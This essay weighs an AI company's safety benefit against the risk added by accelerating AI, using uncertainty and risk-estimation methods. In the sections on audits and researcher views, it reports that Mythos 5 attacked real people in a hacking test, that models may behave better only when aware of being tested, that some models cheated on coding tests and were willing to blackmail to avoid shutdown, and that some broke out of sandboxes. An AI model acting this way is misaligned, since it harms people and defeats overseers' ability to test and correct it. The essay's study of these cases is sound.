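AI companies publish their own assessments of how dangerous their models are, and Anthropic has promised regular risk reports, but a company has an interest in what its reports conclude. The Belfer Center describes companies' preparedness frameworks and testing as useful, but says they follow no common standard and are vulnerable to competitive pressure. An outside audit can reduce the conflict of interest. The July incident allowed a direct comparison between a company's analysis and an outside one, because Anthropic and AISI analyzed it separately and both published their findings on 23 October 2026.

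Anthropic restarted several models from the same point in a transcript of the incident. Kumari reported in Business Standard (*Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*) that Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of these replays, while three other models did so in 0% to 13%. Replays fix one weakness of the original count, because every model faces the same situation many times. However, they cover only a situation that Mythos 5 got itself into. The other models might never have reached it, or might have gone wrong elsewhere.

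In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) rebuilt AISI's exercise as a simulation. They gave Mythos 5 a summary of what it had done so far, then either let it continue or asked whether an attack would do harm. It often attacked in situations where, when asked, it said an attack would harm real people. In its written reasoning, it often concluded on invalid grounds that the targets were simulated. According to The Indian Express, the model attacked just as often after the researchers edited the summary to make clear that the target was a real person with no connection to the test. They found similar results in other companies' models, though the problems were especially prominent in Mythos 5.

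These experiments reveal much more than a count of incidents does, but they didn't settle why newer models behaved better, which matters most for estimating the safety benefit. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reported that Anthropic and AISI both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model they had tested, but disagreed about whether newer models had improved through better training or were just more aware of being tested. If training is the reason, Anthropic has a method that works on current models, but if awareness is the reason, much of the improvement may disappear outside the test. The same doubt applies to Mythos 5.2, which Help Net Security reported in November was less inclined to break out of sandboxes, the sealed environments in which companies test their models.

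Järviniemi and colleagues advise testers to treat bad behavior as important evidence even when the model's reasoning describes the situation as a simulation. There is no equivalent rule for good behavior, because a model may behave well only because it has noticed the test, and its reasoning may not show this. An estimate of safety benefit needs firm evidence that a safety method worked, which is harder to get from an audit than firm evidence that it failed.

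### One company's risk and the world's risk

Suppose auditors solved all these problems and found that a company's models add 0.1 percentage points to catastrophic risk, while those of its only rival add 0.5. The company might claim the difference, 0.4 points, as its safety benefit. But what it has done for the world depends on how dangerous the rival would have been without it, and the same audit result is consistent with very different answers:

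- If the rival's models would have been exactly as dangerous, total risk would have been 0.5 points instead of 0.6. The company has added 0.1 points.
- If the rival copied the company's safeguards and its models would otherwise have added 0.8 points, the company has removed 0.2 points.
- If the company took half of the rival's customers, and the rival's risk is proportional to its number of customers, the rival would have added 1 point. The company has removed 0.4 points.

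Evidence that models get safer over time has the same problem. If Mythos 5.2 is safer than Mythos 5, Anthropic has reduced a risk that it created by building Mythos 5. This makes the world safer than it would have been without Anthropic only if a rival would otherwise have released something as dangerous, or if rivals use what Anthropic learned.

### How long others take to adopt a safety method

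Evidence about one company's models doesn't show how rivals behave, but some of that behavior can be dated. To study acceleration, researchers measure how long rivals take to match a new model. They could also measure how long others take to discover or adopt a safety method after it appears at one company. To avoid picking only the successes, they would choose the safety methods before looking at the dates.

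Discovery and adoption need separate measurements, because a short delay can have opposite implications for the company's credit. If outsiders independently find the same method a month later, the company deserves about a month's credit, but if a rival copies the method a month later, the company may have influenced the rival a great deal. Sparse autoencoders, an interpretability tool, are an example of independent discovery, and Cunningham's team published a few weeks before Anthropic. Safety frameworks are closer to copying. Eleven companies besides Anthropic had one by February 2026, but Anthropic was not alone in promoting the idea, so we can't tell from the dates how much later the rivals would have acted without Anthropic.

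Some methods in such a study will have no adopters yet, and leaving them out would make the average gap too short. Researchers can record these gaps as "more than two years", for example, but a long gap may mean either that the company was far ahead or that nobody else thought the method was worth having. A rival may also announce a method long before it starts using it properly. Outsiders can easily check when a company released a model, but they usually can't check when it began running a filter, or how well the filter works.

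The result would be a number of months, which still has to become a change in risk. Call the number of months by which a company brought forward others' use of a method L, and the risk removed by each month of use d. The benefit is then:

B = L × d

This has the same form as A = m × h, the harm from acceleration, and the same weakness, because d is as hard to observe as h. The biological forecasts can give a rough value for d. A reduction of 0.85 points a year is about 0.07 points a month, so if one company's example led all the others to install good filters six months sooner, the benefit would be about 0.4 points. This is an upper limit, because the 0.85 points also include the effect of screening DNA orders.

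The value of d also depends on when those six months fall. The forecast assumes AI that enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus, but the models in Active Site's 2025 trial didn't help more novices finish three simpler tasks. Filters that arrived six months early in 2025 would have prevented very little harm that year, but filters that arrive six months early could prevent much more once AI can reliably guide a novice through the work.

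## How do beliefs about alignment difficulty change both estimates?

The risk added by a month of acceleration (h) and the safety benefit (B) both depend on how hard it is to align dangerous AI. If alignment is easy, the world loses little when AI arrives a month early or when a company does no safety research. In 2023 Anthropic's founders described three scenarios for how hard alignment might be, but didn't say how likely each one was.

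### Anthropic's three scenarios

In the optimistic scenario, existing techniques are already largely sufficient for alignment. Anthropic named two of them, reinforcement learning from human feedback and Constitutional AI, which trains a model to follow written principles. The main remaining dangers would be misuse and upheavals such as widespread automation or a shift in power between countries. The founders noted that much less would then depend on what their company did.

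In the intermediate scenario, catastrophe is plausible, but a large scientific and engineering effort can prevent it. The founders expected safety research to matter most here. They thought steady improvement of methods like Constitutional AI would achieve a lot at the easier end of this scenario, while interpretability seemed the most promising approach at the harder end.

In the pessimistic scenario, nobody can control a system that is broadly more capable than people, so nobody should build one. Anthropic would collect evidence that safety techniques fail and urge the world's institutions to prevent the development of dangerous AI. If the problem were slightly less hopeless, Anthropic might push for a halt in AI progress while researchers worked on safety.

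It's hard to tell which scenario we are in, because the pessimistic one may look like the optimistic one until very powerful systems exist. The founders concluded that Anthropic should act as if it might be in a pessimistic scenario until it had enough evidence that it wasn't. This rule for being cautious doesn't provide the probabilities needed to estimate h or B.

### Where researchers stand

Jan Leike, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, wrote in *Alignment is not solved* (2026) that he had never been more optimistic. He had been nervous in early 2025, when companies were greatly increasing their use of reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. Some of the resulting models lied or cheated on coding tests, and most were willing to blackmail people to avoid being shut down.

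His team measures alignment with an AI auditor that puts a model in a scenario such as an imminent shutdown and tries to make it misbehave. Another AI judges the result. Anthropic's models improved greatly on this measure between May and November 2025, and OpenAI's and Google's improved too. Leike thought the models' awareness of being tested explained only a small part of Anthropic's progress. Simple changes to training had also nearly eliminated one kind of misbehavior, which included the blackmail.

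Leike nevertheless called this alignment "on easy mode", because people can still read and understand what the models produce. Nobody knows how to align superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. He plans to build a model that is as good at alignment research as his own team and trustworthy enough to work on that problem. A commenter objected that scientists correct one another because they make different mistakes, but copies of one model would share the same subtle mistakes. Six months after Leike's post, Mythos 5 targeted real people during the UK AI Security Institute's hacking exercise, so the improvement he measured did not extend to every later model and setting.

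Leike's colleague Evan Hubinger was more worried. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), adapted from a document he wrote for Anthropic staff, he agreed that most current models are quite well aligned, but he thought researchers had not yet faced the main difficulties. People who can check a model's work can find a fault, correct it and try again, but they can't do this reliably when a system's actions are too complex to understand.

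In early 2024 Hubinger had estimated the chance that each of three causes of misalignment would prove catastrophic:

- Training a model to predict text would make it misaligned by itself (5–10%).
- Reinforcement learning would accidentally favor a misaligned personality among the many that a model can imitate (10–15%).
- Training on long tasks in the real world, such as running a company, would reward a model for gathering money and power (20–25%).

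Almost two years later, he had lowered only the first estimate, to 1–5%. He thought the misaligned personalities seen so far were the easy kind, because their bad intentions were visible in the models' written reasoning. Companies had not yet done much of the long-task training that worried him most. If the three causes are independent and his other estimates stayed the same, the mostly good news about current models had lowered his implied chance that at least one proves catastrophic only from 32–43% to 29–39%.

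Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* (2026) shows even more disagreement among researchers outside Anthropic. Adrià Garriga-Alonso left his AI safety job because he thought current strategies would be enough and saw no point in more speculative work. David Dalrymple, a programme director at a British government research agency, cut his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%, even assuming no further progress on alignment. Amodei has put the chance of things going "really, really badly" at 25%. The computer scientist Stuart Russell thinks safe AI is possible but that companies won't achieve it without regulation, because they would have to make their systems millions of times safer.

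Dalrymple's revision lowers the maximum value of B. If the extinction risk without further progress is 5–8%, all future alignment research together can reduce it by at most 5–8 percentage points, compared with 40–50 under his earlier view. Ryan Greenblatt, the chief scientist at Redwood Research, thinks effort matters much more. In *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (2025), his estimates of the chance of an AI takeover range from 7%, with strong international cooperation and ten years for safety work, to 75% with the least effort.

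Surveys give a rough picture of wider opinion. Longterm Wiki's *Misaligned Catastrophe* (2026) cites expert estimates of extinction risk by 2100 with a median of 5% and a mean of 14.4%. The source is a machine-written summary, so its figures should be treated with some caution. The mean is almost three times the median, which suggests that a minority gave very high answers.

### What one month is worth

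Even with a reliable figure for total risk, we could not work out h from it. Someone who thinks the risk of catastrophe is 90% whatever people do should put h at zero, while someone who thinks it is 10% but that effort can greatly reduce it should put h well above zero. h depends on how much safer the world becomes in a month, and so on what people do with that month. A delay helps little if it slows safety research as much as the rest of AI research, but it could help a lot if safety researchers keep working at full speed while dangerous AI arrives later. The number of safety researchers matters too. Hobbhahn and Räuker estimated that only about one in a hundred AI papers in 2021 focused on safety.

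Longterm Wiki's *AI Acceleration Tradeoff Model* scores safety research and governance from 0 to 1 on how ready they are for transformative AI, then tries to estimate how much risk an extra year to prepare would remove. The last column below divides its yearly figures by twelve.

| Readiness | Risk removed by a year's delay, in percentage points | Per month |
|---|---|---|
| Very low (the wiki's view of today) | 2–4 | 0.17–0.33 |
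| Low | 1.5–3 | 0.13–0.25 |
| Moderate | 0.5–2 | 0.04–0.17 |
| High | 0.1–0.5 | 0.01–0.04 |
| Nearly sufficient | Less than 0.1 | Less than 0.01 |

These are guesses, and the wiki describes its readiness scale as inherently subjective, but they still show how much h affects A, the harm from acceleration. Suppose release dates and benchmark scores had established that a company brought dangerous AI forward by two to three months. Three months at the wiki's highest monthly figure would add 1 percentage point of risk, while two months at 0.01 points per month would add 0.02 points. That is a fifty-fold range for A. Uncertainty about the months contributes only a factor of 1.5, and the rest comes from h.

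The pattern in the table also depends on the assumption that each extra year helps most when readiness is low. This is reasonable if every partial improvement removes some risk. But if alignment methods are of no use until they are finished, almost all of the reduction in risk comes in the year a method is completed. Longterm Wiki's list of its model's limitations includes this possibility, that risk is concentrated around particular thresholds.

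A second set of estimates comes from people who study how AI might take over. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* (2026) is a scenario in which the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Eli Lifland, a co-author, compared this plan with several alternatives. *What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026) reports Lifland's median estimates. Some of them appear below, with his chances of avoiding a takeover converted to chances of a takeover.

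| Plan | Time from AI that automates coding to AI capable of takeover | Chance of takeover |
|---|---|---|
| Race at nearly full speed | About 1 year | 75% |
| Leading company spends some of its lead on safety | About 1.1 years | 60% |
| Domestic regulation buys time | About 1.5 years | 55% |
| Verified international slowdown | About 6 years | 28% |

Dividing the fall in risk by the extra time doesn't give a consistent h. Moving from the race to the plan in which a company spends its lead removes 15 points of risk in a little over a month, or about 12 points a month. Moving from that plan to the international slowdown removes another 32 points in almost five years, or about half a point a month. If time alone explained the difference in risk, the first rate wouldn't be more than twenty times the second. The first rate is also unreliable because the two durations used to calculate it are so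 close that rounding could change the result.

The plans also differ in how much safety work people do in the time available. In the race, companies need to devote only 1% of their resources to safety. Lifland's estimate includes 200 researcher-years of safety work for the race and a million for the international slowdown. He says he is very much not confident in the precise figures, but he is confident that the international plan is much better than the race.

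His co-authors disagree about the level of risk but perhaps less about how much it can change. In the race scenario, Daniel Kokotajlo puts the chance of takeover at 90% and Greenblatt at 45%. If the leading company spends some of its lead on safety, Kokotajlo's estimate falls to about 70% and Greenblatt's to about 20%, drops of about 20 and 25 points. These figures come from different parts of the project and may not rest on identical assumptions, so the similarity may be partly luck.

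The months in Lifland's table also fall in the final stretch, when AI can already automate coding and researchers can study, and get help from, systems close to the dangerous ones. A company that speeds up AI today may shorten that stretch, or it may shorten only the years before it. Applying Lifland's half a point a month to an ordinary month in 2026 would therefore probably overstate the harm of acceleration.

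### How delay can cost lives or add risk

So far h has counted only the good that people could do with more time. The philosopher Nick Bostrom thinks this leaves out most of what matters to people now alive. His *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal disease. About 170,000 people die every day, and superintelligence might prevent most of those deaths by curing diseases and reversing ageing.

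He first considers a choice between launching superintelligence now and never launching it. If people have 40 years left on average, and a successful launch would give them 1,400, then launching increases their life expectancy whenever

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

where x is the chance that the launch kills everyone. This is true for any x below about 97%.

We can't learn much about h from such a stark choice, so Bostrom also asks how long it is worth waiting for safety research to make the launch less dangerous. If remaining life expectancy is 40 years, as he assumes, about 2.5% of people die each year, or 0.2% each month. Someone who only wants as many people alive today as possible to survive into the new era should therefore wait another month only if doing so cuts the risk from AI by at least about 0.2 percentage points. The threshold is lower if the launch is very dangerous, since some of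 those who die waiting would have died in the launch anyway.

Longterm Wiki's figure for today, 0.17 to 0.33 points a month, is close to this threshold. Someone who accepts both sets of assumptions could conclude that a month's delay is slightly good or slightly bad for people alive now, depending on where h falls in the range.

Bostrom's result depends heavily on whose interests count. He considers only existing people, and in the online discussion *Optimal timing for superintelligence* he apparently replied that he would not argue this is the correct standpoint. In 2003 he showed that if future generations also count, very long delays can be worthwhile when they reduce existential risk. The formula for A leaves out deaths from disease, so anyone who cares about them has to count them separately.

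Delay can also increase catastrophic risk itself, and that increase does belong in h. *How do AI timelines affect existential risk?* argues that superintelligence could reduce other dangers, such as those from synthetic biology, so delaying it leaves people exposed to them for longer. On this view, delay tends to reduce total risk only if the risk from AI is high relative to the other risks. A war could also make AI more dangerous, and so could a stockpile of better chips that lets progress jump once a pause ends.

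Slowing down only some developers may let less careful ones take the lead. Longterm Wiki estimates that one country's regulation might remove 2–4 points of risk by delaying AI for a year, but add back 0.5–2 points by moving development elsewhere. According to Hamamoto, AI 2040 is sympathetic to an indefinite worldwide halt but expects it to break down within a decade or so. Alignment researchers would have had only older systems to study, so the race would restart with less safety progress than under a slowdown that allowed some development. Bostrom also warns that poorly implemented pauses could do more harm than good.

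These objections concern deliberate slowdowns, so they apply less directly to a company's acceleration of AI. If Anthropic had never existed, there would have been no treaty that could collapse or pause that could end suddenly. But rivals would have been leading, so the time gained might have gone to companies that spent less of it on safety.

### One belief, two estimates

Bostrom's timing model suggests how h varies with alignment difficulty. In the model, very fast safety progress favors an earlier launch because a short delay is enough. Very slow progress also favors an earlier launch because waiting achieves little, unless the launch is so dangerous, with so little hope of making it safer, that it should never happen. The longest waits are worthwhile when progress is intermediate to slow.

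| Scenario | Risk added by a month's acceleration (h) | Safety benefit (B) |
|---|---|---|
| Optimistic: existing methods largely suffice | Small | Small for alignment research, perhaps larger for protection against misuse |
| Intermediate: a large effort can succeed | Large, if people use the time for safety work | Largest, if developers adopt the new methods in time |
| Pessimistic: no method can work | Near zero if the time goes to research that can't succeed, large if it goes to agreeing a halt | Little from today's methods, possibly a lot from a convincing warning |

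Hobbhahn and Räuker suggested a simpler rule, that the harder alignment is, the stronger the case against any acceleration. The rule holds from the optimistic scenario to the intermediate one. In the pessimistic scenario, it depends on politics, because more time helps only if governments use it to stop. AI 2040 gives estimates from 3% to 15% for the chance that its international plan happens, and all five people who gave estimates thought a race at nearly full speed was the most likely path.

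The value of a warning also depends on politics. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 80% unless governments halt development, and evidence from one company raises the chance of a successful halt by 1 percentage point. That evidence would reduce the chance of catastrophe by 0.8 points, more than many technical methods could in the intermediate scenario. Insiders have issued warnings. In July 2026 more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to pace AI development, and in September Amodei published an essay called *We Must Pace the Frontier*. But a company might also reduce the chance of a halt by making the race look responsible.

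In the intermediate scenario, h and B are large for the same reason. Both measure how much safety work reduces risk, h by counting the work that everyone loses when AI arrives sooner, and B by counting the work that one company adds. A simple model makes the connection clear. Let s be the risk that the whole field's safety work removes in an average month, T the number of months until dangerous AI arrives, and f the share of the useful work that exists only because of the company. Then:

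A = m × s

B = f × T × s

If the company brings dangerous AI forward by three months and has five years to do its research, its safety benefit equals the harm from acceleration when f is 3 ÷ 60, or 5%. If s is 0.2 percentage points, both are 0.6 points. If alignment turns out to be easy and s is 0.01, both are 0.03 points. Believing that alignment is easier makes both estimates twenty times smaller, but they remain equal.

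A critic who combines a high h with a negligible B therefore needs a reason beyond alignment difficulty. The critic could argue that f is small because rivals would have done the company's safety research anyway, or that the time matters because of politics, not research. A defender who combines a high B with a negligible h also needs a reason, which might be that the company's methods will be ready long before anyone needs them, so losing a few months doesn't matter.

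The s terms don't cancel exactly, partly because protection against misuse, such as filters that block help with biological weapons, would still be valuable if alignment were easy. Optimism about alignment therefore shrinks that part of B less than the part that comes from alignment research. This may raise the estimate of a company's net effect, but only if the world could not have used the extra months to build equally good protection by other means.

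Months also differ in value, as Karnofsky argued. If the company shortens the final stretch, and a month there is worth four average months, the company would have to supply 20% of the field's useful safety work to break even, rather than 5%.

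## Does a more uncertain benefit bias the net verdict?

Break-even calculations are harder when acceleration, the value of a month and the safety benefit are all ranges rather than single numbers. The safety benefit, B, usually has the widest range because it multiplies the most guesses. A wider range alone doesn't bias the verdict toward either side. A kitchen scale that always reads 50 grams too heavy is biased, while one that reads 200 grams too heavy half the time and 200 grams too light the other half has a large spread but no bias, because its errors average out over many weighings.

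A precise estimate can also be biased. The removal test gave a narrow estimate of Anthropic's acceleration of AI, about one week, but it is probably too low. An uncertain estimate of the safety benefit might be right on average, but nobody can check this by repeated measurement, because there is only one world to observe.

A wide range for the benefit can't bias the net verdict until someone combines the ranges into one number. People do this in several ways, which bias the verdict in different directions.

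### An invented company

Suppose a company brings dangerous AI forward by one month, and each month adds 0.1 percentage points of risk. The harm from acceleration, A, is 0.1 points. The company's safety work addresses a danger that accounts for 5 points of risk. The method has a 20% chance of working on dangerous models and a 25% chance of being adopted by the developers who need it, and there is a 40% chance that nothing as good would have appeared in time. The safety benefit, B, is 5 × 0.2 × 0.25 × 0.4, which is also 0.1 points.

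All these numbers are invented. Each is a median, so the true value is as likely to be above it as below it. Each also has an uncertainty factor. A factor of 3 means a 90% chance that the true value lies between a third of the median and three times the median. The errors are independent and lognormal, meaning their logarithms follow a bell curve, so the true value is as likely to be at least double the median as at most half of it.

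| Quantity | Median | Factor either way | Average ÷ median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Months of acceleration | 1 | 3 | 1.25 |
| Risk added per month | 0.1 points | 5 | 1.61 |
| **Harm, A** | 0.1 points | 7 | 2.0 |
| Risk the method addresses | 5 points | 3 | 1.25 |
| Chance that it works on dangerous models | 20% | 5 | 1.61 |
| Chance of adoption | 25% | 3 | 1.25 |
| Chance that nothing as good would have appeared | 40% | 2 | 1.09 |
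| **Benefit, B** | 0.1 points | 10 | 2.8 |

Multiplying the factors for A would give 15, but the two errors are rarely both at their largest in the same direction. A better estimate adds the squares of the factors' logarithms, takes the square root and converts back. The logarithms of 3 and 5 are 1.10 and 1.61. Their squares add up to 3.80, the square root is 1.95, and e to the power 1.95 is about 7. The same steps give a factor of about 10 for B.

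The 90% range is therefore 0.014 to 0.70 points for A and 0.01 to 1.04 points for B. Both are much wider than the range for the months, which is a third of a month to three months. Knowing the months exactly would only narrow A's factor from 7 to 5, because most of the uncertainty comes from the value of a month. With these numbers, the harm is more certain than the benefit, but most of that difference disappears once both are stated as risk.

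### Medians and averages

The median benefit equals the median harm, but the average benefit is larger, because an estimate that is too low by some factor misses by more than one that is too high by the same factor. If a quantity is equally likely to be 0.3 or 0.033, each a factor of 3 from 0.1, its average is 0.17. The wider the range, the further the average rises above the median, so the more uncertain benefit averages 0.28 points while the harm averages 0.20. On average, the company reduces risk by 0.07 points. The benefit still exceeds the harm only half of the time, but when it does, the difference tends to be larger than when the harm exceeds the benefit.

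Averages are the better guide to how much the company has changed the chance of a catastrophe. The harm (A) and the benefit (B) are both changes in probability, so someone who thinks a safeguard is equally likely to remove 0.3 or 0.033 points of risk should bet as if it removed 0.17. Comparing medians shows only whether the benefit is more likely than not to exceed the harm. Here, using medians to estimate the change in risk biases the verdict against the company, because they understate B more than A.

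Adding up medians has a similar effect when a company has several routes to a benefit. Suppose it has three independent routes, each with a median of 0.033 points and an uncertainty factor of 10. The medians still add up to 0.1, but the median of the total is about 0.16, because at least one of the three routes is fairly likely to do much better than its median.

About two-fifths of the average benefit comes from the 5% of cases in which the company removes more than 1 point of risk, and the evidence about those cases is the thinnest. The bell curve also includes some impossible probabilities above 100%, and capping them lowers the average benefit to 0.24 points. The curve doesn't allow for safety work that does harm. Rob Wiblin's odds for alignment and security work suggest it could backfire about 40% of the time. If the company's work did so, on the same scale as its successes, the average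 benefit would fall to about 0.06 points, well below the harm from acceleration.

Averages favor whichever side has the wider range, which could easily be the harm rather than the company's benefit. Longterm Wiki's guesses for the value of a month ran from less than 0.01 to 0.33 points, so a factor of 5 may be too small. With a factor of 10 instead and everything else unchanged, the average harm would be 0.33 points against a benefit of 0.28.

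People who give a "best guess" seldom say whether they mean a median or an average. If both guesses of 0.1 were averages, the harm and the benefit would be equal on average, however wide the ranges. But the medians would be 0.05 for the harm and 0.036 for the benefit, and the benefit would exceed the harm only 43% of the time.

### Leaving out what nobody has quantified

The simplest rule is to count only what someone has measured. If we set the harm at its median and leave out the benefit, the invented company adds 0.1 points of risk. This rule biases the verdict against any company whose safety work is useful. Other fields have evidence on whether people judge this way.

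Karnofsky dealt with a milder version of the rule in 2011, long before he joined Anthropic. GiveWell, the charity evaluator he co-founded, had been arguing with Giving What We Can, which also recommends charities. In a 2010 exchange, Will Crouch of Giving What We Can discussed a charity that spent about 74% of its money on expanding programs that treat children for worms. He said that even if one assumed, very implausibly, that the rest was wasted, the charity would still provide a year of healthy life for $4.60, slightly better than the most optimistic estimate for a leading tuberculosis treatment. He concluded that nobody needed to study the rest of its spending before recommending the charity.

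Crouch's method gives a lower bound, which holds if the unmeasured part can't do harm and the measured part is accurate. Karnofsky challenged the second condition because the published cost figures might contain large errors. Both conditions fail for an AI company, since safety work can backfire and the measured acceleration omits any effect on rivals.

The same rule can favor a company when the omitted item is a harm. Someone who credits Anthropic with the safety frameworks that other companies adopted, but counts only the week of acceleration that the removal test found, leaves out most of the possible harm. The rule biases the verdict against whichever side has fewer records. That is usually the benefit, but there are also few records of how competition affects rivals.

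### Shrinking a noisy estimate

An unbiased estimate can become biased if someone chooses it because it is high. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) showed that people who choose the option with the highest estimated value should expect it to be worth less than its estimate. The forum entry *Optimizer’s curse* reproduces the paper's simplest illustration, in which three options are all worth zero and each estimate has a random error with a standard deviation of one. The highest of the three estimates is 0.85 on average, so people who pick it will be disappointed by that amount on average. The disappointment shrinks when the options truly differ in value. Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected their figures for those cases after finding an error in their simulation, but the pattern remained.

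The curse affects less certain estimates more. Suppose a researcher is choosing between two jobs that are both truly worth zero, and the errors in the estimates have standard deviations of 1 and 3. Each job looks better half of the time. When the job with the more certain estimate looks better, its estimate is 0.25 too high on average, but when the other job looks better, its estimate is 2.3 too high. A researcher who joins an AI company because it came top of a list of ways to reduce risk should therefore expect its benefit to be smaller than it looked. The curse doesn't affect someone who assesses one company without having picked it for its score. It does affect a critic who searches many companies for the most harmful one, who will tend to overestimate the harm instead.

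The usual remedy is to pull each estimate towards a prior, meaning what one would have expected before seeing it, and to pull noisier estimates further. Karnofsky argued for this in GiveWell's *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011), though Coverage Critic's *The Optimizer’s Curse & Wrong-Way Reductions* (2019) notes that he didn't mention the optimizer's curse directly. One of Karnofsky's examples is the website BeerAdvocate, which in effect gives each beer ten extra reviews at the site's average score of 3.66. A beer with three five-star reviews then scores 3.97, while one with 200 reviews averaging 4.75 scores 4.70.

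When the prior and the errors both follow bell curves, the formula is:

adjusted estimate = w × estimate + (1 − w) × prior

w = V ÷ (V + E)

V is the variance (the squared standard deviation) of the prior, and E is the variance of the estimate's error. In Karnofsky's example, the prior has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the estimate is 10. If the error's standard deviation is also 1, w is one-half and the adjusted estimate is 5. If the error's standard deviation is 10, the adjusted estimate is about 0.1. Karnofsky had asked Dario Amodei, who co-founded Anthropic a decade later, to work out the mathematics.

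We also need a prior for the invented company. Suppose that, before studying it, we expected its harm and its benefit each to be about 0.01 points, with an uncertainty factor of 10. If we count in multiples again, the estimate gets 58% of the weight for the harm and 49% for the benefit. The table compares the resulting verdicts, in percentage points of risk, with those of the other rules.

| Rule | Harm | Benefit | Net effect | Tilt, compared with plain averages |
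|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count only the harm, at its median | 0.10 | 0 | −0.10 | Against the company |
| Compare medians | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0 | Against |
| Compare averages | 0.20 | 0.28 | +0.07 | None |
| Shrink both, then compare averages | 0.058 | 0.051 | −0.007 | Against |
| Shrink only the benefit, then compare averages | 0.20 | 0.05 | −0.15 | Strongly against |

The estimates of benefit and harm both need shrinking, because the harm also depends on a guess about the value of a month. It is easy to shrink only the benefit, because it sounds more doubtful.

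Shrinkage doesn't always count against the company. If we had expected both quantities to be about 1 point instead of 0.01, the formula would raise both estimates, the benefit by more, and the net effect would be +0.14. The result therefore depends on the prior, for which there is no obvious reference class. David Barry, commenting on the GiveWell essay, showed how much a prior can matter even for ordinary charities. He took a published estimate of $100 per life saved for treating a parasitic disease, and assumed that only 5% of charities would do better. The typical charity would then save a life for about $4,500 if charities vary 10,000-fold in cost-effectiveness, but for about $260 if they vary only tenfold. He later noticed that he had failed to adjust the $100 estimate itself.

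Toby Ord, a philosopher who was also at Giving What We Can, agreed with the principle of shrinkage but thought that bell curves were the wrong shape for some problems, including those where tiny probabilities multiply enormous stakes. Under a bell curve, an extravagant claim with a proportionately large error counts for less than a modest one. If very large effects are more common than the curve allows, it discounts extravagant claims too heavily. Ord's objection matters here because much of the invented company's average benefit comes from rare, large successes. Karnofsky replied that a bell curve was a more reasonable approximation in such cases than Ord believed, and that most of his own argument didn't depend on it.

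Karnofsky also objected that when people rank charities by estimated value alone, the charities have no reason to be open about their work. AI companies could also benefit from vagueness. If the invented company published less about which rivals use its method, the uncertainty factor for adoption might grow from 3 to 5. With the median unchanged, the average benefit would rise from 0.28 to 0.36 points, so the company would look better because outsiders knew less. Shrinking the estimate toward a sceptical prior removes this reward.

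Neither Karnofsky nor Amodei wanted people to rely on the formula to make real decisions. Karnofsky preferred rules of thumb, such as giving more weight to conclusions that several unrelated lines of analysis support. Amodei wrote in the comments that numbers are "dangerously seductive", because the caveats seem to disappear once people write the numbers down. He thought expected-value estimates were useful for raising red flags but rarely decisive. He also thought detailed modeling was a bad way to choose between reducing global catastrophic risks and helping the poor abroad, because most of the threats were not well understood and were relatively far off.

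### Judging too early

The timing of a verdict can bias it even when every estimate is sound. In the earlier break-even calculation, the company's three months of acceleration added 0.6 points of risk and its five years of safety work removed 0.6 points. Suppose all the acceleration happens in the first year. Someone who counts only what the company has done by the end of that year will find 0.6 points of harm and 0.12 points of benefit.

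This bias against the company disappears if the acceleration is spread as evenly as the safety work, because the first year would then contain a fifth of each. The bias grows if the safety research pays off only once AI can automate research, as Karnofsky expects.

Early verdicts can also be too favorable if people count promises as achievements. Anyone who gave Anthropic credit in 2023 for its pledge to pause, which it later dropped, made this mistake. Some harms also come late, since a new competitor may take years to lead rivals to spend more or test less. Still, an early verdict based only on what has already happened will usually be biased against the company.

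### Uncertainty that both sides share

The invented example treats all errors as independent, although the harm and the benefit both depend on how much safety work achieves. If the factor-of-5 uncertainties about the value of a month and about whether the method works are the same uncertainty, then whenever one estimate is too low, so is the other.

The shared error leaves the medians and averages unchanged but makes the comparison between benefit and harm less uncertain. The ratio of benefit to harm has an uncertainty factor of 21 with independent errors and about 8 with the shared error. If new evidence doubled the median benefit to 0.2 points, the chance that it exceeded the harm would be 65% with independent errors and 71% with the shared one. Part of the uncertainty in the safety benefit therefore doesn't affect the net verdict, because it applies equally to the harm.

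Some uncertainties push the estimated safety benefit and the estimated harm from acceleration in opposite directions. If time is valuable mainly because governments could use it to agree on a halt, as in the pessimistic scenario for alignment, a month's delay may be worth a great deal while technical safety research achieves little. If the two errors always went in opposite directions, the ratio of benefit to harm would have an uncertainty factor of about 45. The uncertainty of the net verdict therefore depends on which beliefs make a month more valuable and what those beliefs imply about the company's research.

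### When no single number is justified

All these rules assume that a person can put a probability on every possibility. Some philosophers doubt this. Hilary Greaves's *Cluelessness* (2016) distinguishes two ways we can be ignorant of an action's consequences. In the first, helping an old lady across the road slightly delays other people, which changes whom they meet and which children they conceive, and one of those children may become a murderous dictator. But it is just as plausible that not helping her would lead to one, so the two possibilities cancel out in expectation.

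Greaves uses the term "complex cluelessness" for cases where we have specific reasons to expect good indirect effects, different reasons to expect bad ones, and no clear way to weigh them. Her main example is giving out bed nets against malaria. Charity evaluators count the deaths of young children that the nets prevent but leave out the effects on population size, which may matter more and could be good or bad. The arguments that the world is overpopulated aren't symmetrical with the arguments that it is underpopulated, so we have no reason to assume that they cancel out. An AI company's effect on catastrophic risk seems to fit this description, because the evidence that it speeds up a race is quite different from the evidence that rivals copy its safety methods.

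Greaves explores the idea that a person in this position should have imprecise credences, meaning a set of probability distributions instead of one. If the evidence about the invented company allows any value of a month between 0.02 and 0.5 points, and gives no reason to prefer one part of that range, then with the average benefit at 0.28 points, the net effect runs from +0.25 to −0.35 points. The example earlier averaged over a bell curve around 0.1 points, but that average is justified only if the curve is.

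This result differs from a tie between harm and benefit, where another 0.01 points of benefit would make the company's net effect positive. Adding 0.01 points to a range that runs from +0.25 to −0.35 still leaves it unclear whether the net effect is positive or negative. *Should you go with your best guess*, an essay by Anthony DiGiovanni, likewise distinguishes having no reason to think an action good or bad from thinking it precisely neutral.

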